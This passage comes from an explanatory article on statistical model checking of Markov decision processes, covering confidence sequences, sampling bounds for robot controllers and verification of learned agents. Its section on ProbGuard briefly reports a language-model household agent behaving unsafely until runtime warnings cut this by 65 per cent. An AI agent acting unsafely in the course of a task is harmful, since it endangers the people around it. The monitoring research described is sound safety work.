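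The example depends on a coincidence between ε and p and on very uneven sampling. Kueffner and colleagues also say they found no case that reliably makes the existing programs fail, because Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. For a fair coin, the typical largest fluctuations that the law of the iterated logarithm describes outgrow the Hoeffding interval only after about e^(2/δ) samples, which is about 500 million for δ = 0.1. The chance of at least one wrong interval still rises with every check, and the published proofs do not bound it.

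The 2019 algorithm avoids this problem by halving the tolerance with each new phase. Kueffner and colleagues call it the only other sound method they know, but they are judging how it handles the repeated checks, not the overlooked exits.

### Why phases of equal length stop making progress

Halving has a price. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the phases all add the same number of samples and the tolerance shrinks by a constant factor each time, the intervals do not shrink to zero. The formula for c shows why. Suppose that a pair gets v visits per phase. After i phases it has i·v samples, while ln(1/δ_T) has grown to i·ln 2 plus a constant C, which depends on δ, p_min and the number of explored pairs. Therefore

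c = √( (i·ln 2 + C) / (2·i·v) ), which tends to √( ln 2 / (2v) ).

Each new phase adds data but also requires higher confidence, and in the long run the two effects cancel, so c approaches a limit above zero. For v = 10,000 that limit is about 0.006. A pair that only one run in a hundred reaches has v = 100, and its c never falls below 0.059.

Theorem 2 still holds, because it lets the user choose longer phases for a smaller ε. But a fixed setting, such as 10,000 runs per phase, cannot reach every width, however long the program runs. Some of the published widths are hard to reconcile with that setting. An action that each run uses once, and that leads to either the goal or a dead end, would keep an interval about 0.012 wide, yet the program reported a width of 0.0006 for pacman. It probably used growing phases, since the reimplementation by Kueffner and colleagues, which follows the original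 code as closely as possible, makes each phase twice as long as the one before.

Dividing δ more slowly is an alternative to lengthening the phases. If phase i gets a share proportional to 1/i² instead of 1/2^i, the shares still have a finite sum, but ln(1/δ_T) grows only like 2·ln i. In the hundredth phase, the 1/2^i rule contributes 69 to this logarithm and the 1/i² rule about 10. The number of samples needed is proportional to the whole logarithm. With the 1/i² rule, c tends to zero even when all phases have the same length.

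### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need for phases. It gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals are correct, however long sampling continues. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this property is equivalent to being correct at any stopping time that depends on the data, which a procedure needs if it uses its samples to decide when to stop.

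One construction of a confidence interval keeps a score for each possible value q of the unknown probability. The score starts at 1. Before each sample, the construction uses the earlier samples to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the sample, it multiplies the score by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome under q. If q is the true value, the expected factor is always 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The construction therefore discards q when its score exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

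If a coin shows heads every time and we predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) after k heads, the score of q = 0.5 after n tosses is 2^n/(n + 1). For δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20. The score is 16 after seven heads and 28 after eight, so the eighth toss rules out a fair coin. A conventional two-sided test would need only six heads, but we would have to decide beforehand to look after exactly six tosses. Being able to look at any time widens the interval by a factor that grows very slowly with n. The best confidence sequences have a width proportional to √((ln ln n + ln(1/δ))/n), and ln ln n is only 2.6 after a million samples.

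Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among the state-action pairs and run a separate sequence for each pair. The procedure can update its bounds after every sample and use them immediately to choose the next action. Their best method, the value test, applies the betting idea to all successors of a pair together. It then finds the lowest and highest average value that the remaining distributions allow, so it need not divide the pair's tolerance among its successors.

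They compared 20 variants on MDP benchmarks in the grey-box setting. For each model, they divided the number of samples a variant needed by the number the best variant needed. The variant's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. The reimplemented 2019 method includes the improvements by Meggendorfer and colleagues as well as the bug fix.

| Variant | Statistical method | When it calculates | Score |
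|---|---|---|---|
| Value test | Betting on all successors together | Continuously | 1.3 |
| Hoeffding-type confidence sequence | Hoeffding | Continuously | 2.2 |
| Phases growing like i², tolerance shrinking like 1/i² | Hoeffding | After each phase | 6.8 |
| Phases doubling, tolerance halving | Hoeffding | After each phase | 22 |
| Reimplemented 2019 method | Hoeffding | As in the row above, with phases 1,000 times longer | 50 |

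The last three rows use the same kind of interval. The drop from 50 to 22 mainly reflects shorter phases, since a procedure with long phases may have enough data long before it next checks (the two variants also choose actions somewhat differently). The drop from 22 to 6.8 comes from changing how fast the phases grow and how fast the tolerance shrinks. Together, these scheduling changes account for a factor of about 7 out of 38, slightly more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval, while keeping the i² schedule, only lowers the score from 6.8 to 5.9. Most of the remaining improvement came with the move to continuous updates.

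The scores depend partly on how the comparison treats timeouts. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds, and a timeout counted as twice the worst method's number of samples. The reimplemented 2019 method timed out on several models. Both it and the value test finished on csma, a network protocol with 1,038 states. For a width parameter of 0.1, the 2019 method needed about 390,000 samples there and the value test about 21,000.

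## What the method can say about learned and black-box systems

Suppose a neural network steers a robot through a warehouse, and its owner wants to know how likely the robot is to hit someone. The owner can estimate this for the current network by sampling. The 2019 algorithm also uses sampling, but it bounds the probability for every controller the robot might have.

### Testing one controller

Once the network is trained and its choice depends only on the current state, no open choices remain. Gross et al. (2026) write in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* that fixing the policy "collapses" the MDP into a Markov chain.

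If every run has a step limit, the runs are again like tosses of one biased coin. After 149 independent runs without a collision, the owner can state with 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability per run is below 0.02. If it were 0.02 or more, the chance of 149 runs without a collision would be less than 5 per cent.

This test needs only independent runs under realistic conditions and a reliable way to detect a collision. It does not require p_min or observations of the robot's state. The result holds only for the network tested. Retraining produces a different Markov chain, so the test has to be repeated with new runs.

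### Bounding every strategy

Without examining the controller, the algorithm computes an upper bound on the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state. The bound holds for all strategies in the MDP, including those that choose at random or use the whole history of a run, and neural networks that have not been trained yet.

For example, a robot stands at a doorway. It can wait, go through slowly or go through fast. A slow passage ends in a collision with probability 0.005 and a fast one with probability 0.015. Otherwise the robot reaches the other side and the task ends. The worst strategy is to go fast, so the maximum collision probability is 0.015. The algorithm is given p_min = 0.005 but not the probabilities of the individual transitions.

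With δ = 0.05 and five state-action pairs, δ_T in the first phase is 0.000025 for each transition. If 1.5 per cent of the sampled fast passages end in a collision, the upper bound for "fast" is 0.015 + c. Lowering this bound to 0.02 takes about 212,000 sampled fast passages, and the reported interval is then [0.01, 0.02].

The upper end means the robot collides with probability at most 0.02 per task, whatever rule it uses to choose among the three actions. The error tolerance means at most 5 per cent of the reported intervals would miss the true maximum if one repeated the whole sampling procedure many times.

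The bound is 0.02 for every network, so it doesn't estimate the collision probability of any particular one. A network that always goes slowly collides with probability 0.005, and one that always waits never collides. The bound also covers only a single task that starts at the doorway. Over 100 independent tasks, the probability of at least one collision could be as high as 87 per cent. If the robot could go back and forth through the door for ever, the true maximum would be 1, because some passage would eventually end in a collision.

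A bound on all strategies is useful only if the available actions are already reasonably safe. If the robot can also drive straight at a person, the maximum probability is close to 1, which is uninformative about a sensible controller. The owner would first have to block such actions and could then compute a bound for the remaining strategies.

### What breaks when a condition fails

The algorithm learns by counting, so the system has to return to states that the algorithm can recognise. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, note that recognising states is often impossible in practical monitoring. Two camera images are almost never identical, so if each image were a state, nearly every state would have only one sample. Similar situations can be grouped into finitely many abstract states, but this introduces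 error. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the calculation can allow for this error by considering a wider range of transition probabilities. Someone still has to supply a bound on the error.

Grouping states that behave differently can make the result badly wrong. Suppose a robot can turn left or right into one of two rooms that look the same to its sensors. Driving forward is harmless in the left room and always causes a crash in the right one. If 99 per cent of the sampled runs turn left, driving forward seems to cause a crash 1 per cent of the time. With enough samples the algorithm reports an upper bound below 0.02 on the crash probability, yet a strategy that turns right and drives forward always crashes. More runs with the same mix of turns would tighten the bounds around the wrong value.

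The transition probabilities also have to stay the same. If the warehouse floor gets wet after sampling ends, the old counts describe a different system. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. A bound on all strategies still holds if the controller keeps learning, because learning changes only its choices, but a test of that one controller becomes invalid.

The algorithm needs restarts because a run can enter a part of the system it cannot leave, and the algorithm would then learn nothing more about the rest. It also has to be able to choose the actions. Kueffner and colleagues explain that bounds computed from a fixed set of logs can still be correct with the stated confidence, but they may be far apart. For example, if all the logs come from a cautious controller that never chose "fast", the upper bound for that action stays at 1.

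In a game, this applies to the opponent's actions too. A company testing a car in traffic cannot tell other drivers to try their worst manoeuvres. If it treats them as part of the random environment instead, the bound is justified only if they keep driving as they did during the test.

If p_min is wrong, the algorithm can stop looking for exits from a dangerous set of states too early and treat the set as inescapable and safe.

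Finally, the algorithm must be allowed to reach unsafe states while sampling. It even steers sampling toward them, because it favors actions with a high upper bound on the collision probability. In the doorway example, the 212,000 fast passages include about 3,200 collisions. Using the Clopper-Pearson interval would reduce this to about 12,000 passages and 180 collisions, which is still too many for a real warehouse. In a simulator the collisions do no harm, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator, and how well it carries over to the real robot depends on how closely the simulated probabilities match the real ones.

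### What "black box" hides

Under the 2019 definition, only the transitions of a black-box system are hidden and its current state is always visible, whereas in ordinary speech a black box is a system whose inner workings nobody can see.

An opaque neural network can therefore be an acceptable controller. A problem arises when the system under study has a hidden memory that affects what happens next, such as an online service that stores earlier conversations. Its visible output then shows only part of its state, so two moments that look alike can have different futures, as with the two rooms. The unlimited-horizon problem is undecidable in general for such systems. Counting failures over independent runs with a step limit still works if each run begins under the same conditions, but it measures only the behaviour seen in those runs.

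A language model is also closer to a white box when its next-token probabilities can be read, because they don't have to be estimated from samples. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a neural sequence model to build a Markov chain, leaving out unlikely continuations, and checks the chain with PRISM. Because some branches are omitted, the result is an interval. To narrow it, the method adds back the omitted branches that are most likely to be reached and taken, then repeats the check. The interval has no sampling error. The difficulty is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

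### Extensions of the method

Agarwal and colleagues extended the approach from reachability to long-run average reward, such as the average number of jobs a server completes per step. Every run of an MDP eventually stays in some end component, so the value depends on which component that is and on the average reward available there.

For each end component that has passed the exit test, the algorithm computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on this average, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then adds an artificial action, "stay", which leads to a success state with probability l, to a failure state with probability 1 − u, and to an undecided state with probability u − l. If l = 0.6 and u = 0.7, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The highest probability of reaching the success state is a lower bound on the overall value, and counting the undecided state as a success gives an upper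 bound. This turns the new problem into a reachability problem, which the 2019 techniques can handle.

In a continuous-time MDP, the system also spends a random time in each state. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to these waiting times because they have no upper limit, so Agarwal and colleagues use the related Chernoff bounds instead. Estimating one mean waiting time to within 3 per cent, with an error probability of 5 per cent, takes about 9,000 samples. If all the rates are known to within 3 per cent and the transition probabilities are known exactly, the average reward is off by at most about 6 per cent.

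With δ = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes, the black-box interval was narrower than 0.1 on 9 of 15 discrete-time benchmarks and on 4 of 10 continuous-time ones. On zeroconf, a network protocol model with about three million states, the program explored only 487 states and returned [0.923, 1]. A variant applies the tighter grey-box formulas even though the successors are unknown. It reduced the width to about 0.01 or less on all 15 discrete-time benchmarks, but it adds a risk of overlooking a successor. For p_min = 0.05 and 200 samples, the probability of missing a particular successor is at most 0.000035. However, the method reuses the full error tolerance at every check, so the stated confidence lacks a valid proof.

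Many practical problems involve several objectives, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, 2025) look for the best trade-offs by simulating many randomly chosen strategies. A 32-bit number represents each strategy. In each state, a hash function combines this number with the state to select an action, so the program doesn't need to store a table of choices.

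This saves enough memory to handle models too large for exhaustive tools. In finite time, though, the method can guarantee only that a value is achievable, because an untested strategy might do better. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory. A system with two actions in each of 33 states has more fixed-action strategies than there are 32-bit numbers.

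In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues, including Křetínský (2026), study how much interference a strategy can withstand. For example, wind may push a drone to the right when its strategy is to fly up. They define a strategy's breaking point as the smallest number of overridden decisions that makes it miss its required probability of success, and calculate this for the worst case and on average. In one example, where an agent must reach the goal with probability above 0.4, the breaking point is 2 in the worst case and 1.1 on average.

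The work concerns overridden decisions, so it does not solve the problem of changing transition probabilities. It assumes a known model or one learned by statistical model checking. If the model is learned, its statistical error also affects the breaking point, so a guarantee would require carrying the confidence intervals through the calculation of that point.

### Markov models learned from AI agents

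Several recent projects record the runs of a trained agent, fit a Markov model to them and check the model. Most of these projects test a single controller, and their guarantees differ widely.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a PAC guarantee for such agents. Its monitor sorts situations into abstract states using hand-written conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs, uses PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe, and warns when this probability falls below a threshold. The paper's theorem guarantees that, with enough samples, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the agent's behaviour forms a Markov chain over the abstract states, so it does not cover the error that arises when an abstract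 state merges situations with different futures, as with the two rooms.

The number of samples required is also a problem, because it grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly errors in single transitions affect the final probability. In the driving tests this factor was between 10^7 and 10^8, so its square is at least 10^14. Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which covers only the property being monitored. Even so, they collected only 30 runs per scenario, which they say is well below what formal certification requires.

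Their practical results are therefore measurements without a formal guarantee. In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. For a household agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini, adding warnings to the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, while the agent kept 80 per cent of its task completion. These warnings change how the agent behaves, so a chain learned from earlier, unmonitored runs may no longer describe it.

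*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which fits Markov chains to runs of language-model agents and automatically groups similar steps into states. It then tests whether knowing the previous step as well as the current one helps predict the next. If it does, the chosen states leave out something important. This test directly addresses the problem of the two rooms, although passing it doesn't prove that nothing is hidden. On seven controlled test systems, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed by at most 0.053 from the share of held-out runs that succeeded. The reported intervals describe uncertainty within the fitted model and have no PAC guarantee. Tests on raw runs from established benchmarks for coding and customer-service agents are left for future work.

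The guarantee in *RECREG* (2026) covers a fixed number of steps. The method decides whether a reinforcement-learning agent may take an action by checking a learned transition model, either exactly or by simulating paths in it. For a permitted error of 0.05 in the simulated probability and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 738 paths. These paths come from the learned model and take little compute to produce. How well the result applies to the real system depends on how accurate the learned probabilities are, and errors in them accumulate from one step to the next.

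### Křetínský's stated aims

Křetínský now leads a project on verification and the automatic construction of controllers, funded by the European Research Council. The project runs from June 2025 to May 2030, according to Masaryk University's *Intelligence-Oriented Verification&Controller Synthesis*.

In an interview for Masaryk University's *MU will host its 15th ERC grant*, Křetínský calls current AI "inherently unreliable" and says that his team wants to use it where reliability matters most. The team plans to combine slow, well-tested algorithms with AI that is fast and inventive but erratic. He says that using AI more safely requires either simpler systems or limits on what the AI may do. His example is a car whose AI saves fuel. Without limits, it would drive more economically than any human, but nobody could guarantee that it would drive safely. Limiting its behaviour would make a guarantee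 possible but reduce the fuel savings. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot, whose owner has to restrict its actions before a bound on all strategies becomes useful.

The project description in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, promises methods for producing "guaranteed reliable controllers". It describes systems built with machine learning as harder to verify because they are "black-box" in the ordinary sense of the term. A Masaryk University announcement describes the aim as verifying AI planning systems, for instance in robotics and autonomous driving, but it quotes Křetínský only on the grant and the recruitment of students.

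The project's early work goes beyond statistical model checking. CORDIS's *Intelligence-Oriented Verification&Controller Synthesis* lists *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a NeurIPS paper by Rieder, Pranger, Chakraborty, Křetínský and Könighofer. It also lists work on using small decision trees as controllers and on monitoring neural networks. The project also supported *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), which combines sampling with model checking for systems with hidden states, which the 2019 method excludes.

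Ashok and colleagues offer an algorithm for MDPs and stochastic games with unknown probabilities. They name cyber-physical systems as a typical case and make no claim about AI alignment. The Neuron Foundation, a Czech organisation that gave Křetínský an award for young scientists, describes his field in stronger terms, saying on its page that the goal is to "eliminate potential problems entirely with mathematical precision". A PAC guarantee is weaker than that, since it always leaves an error tolerance.
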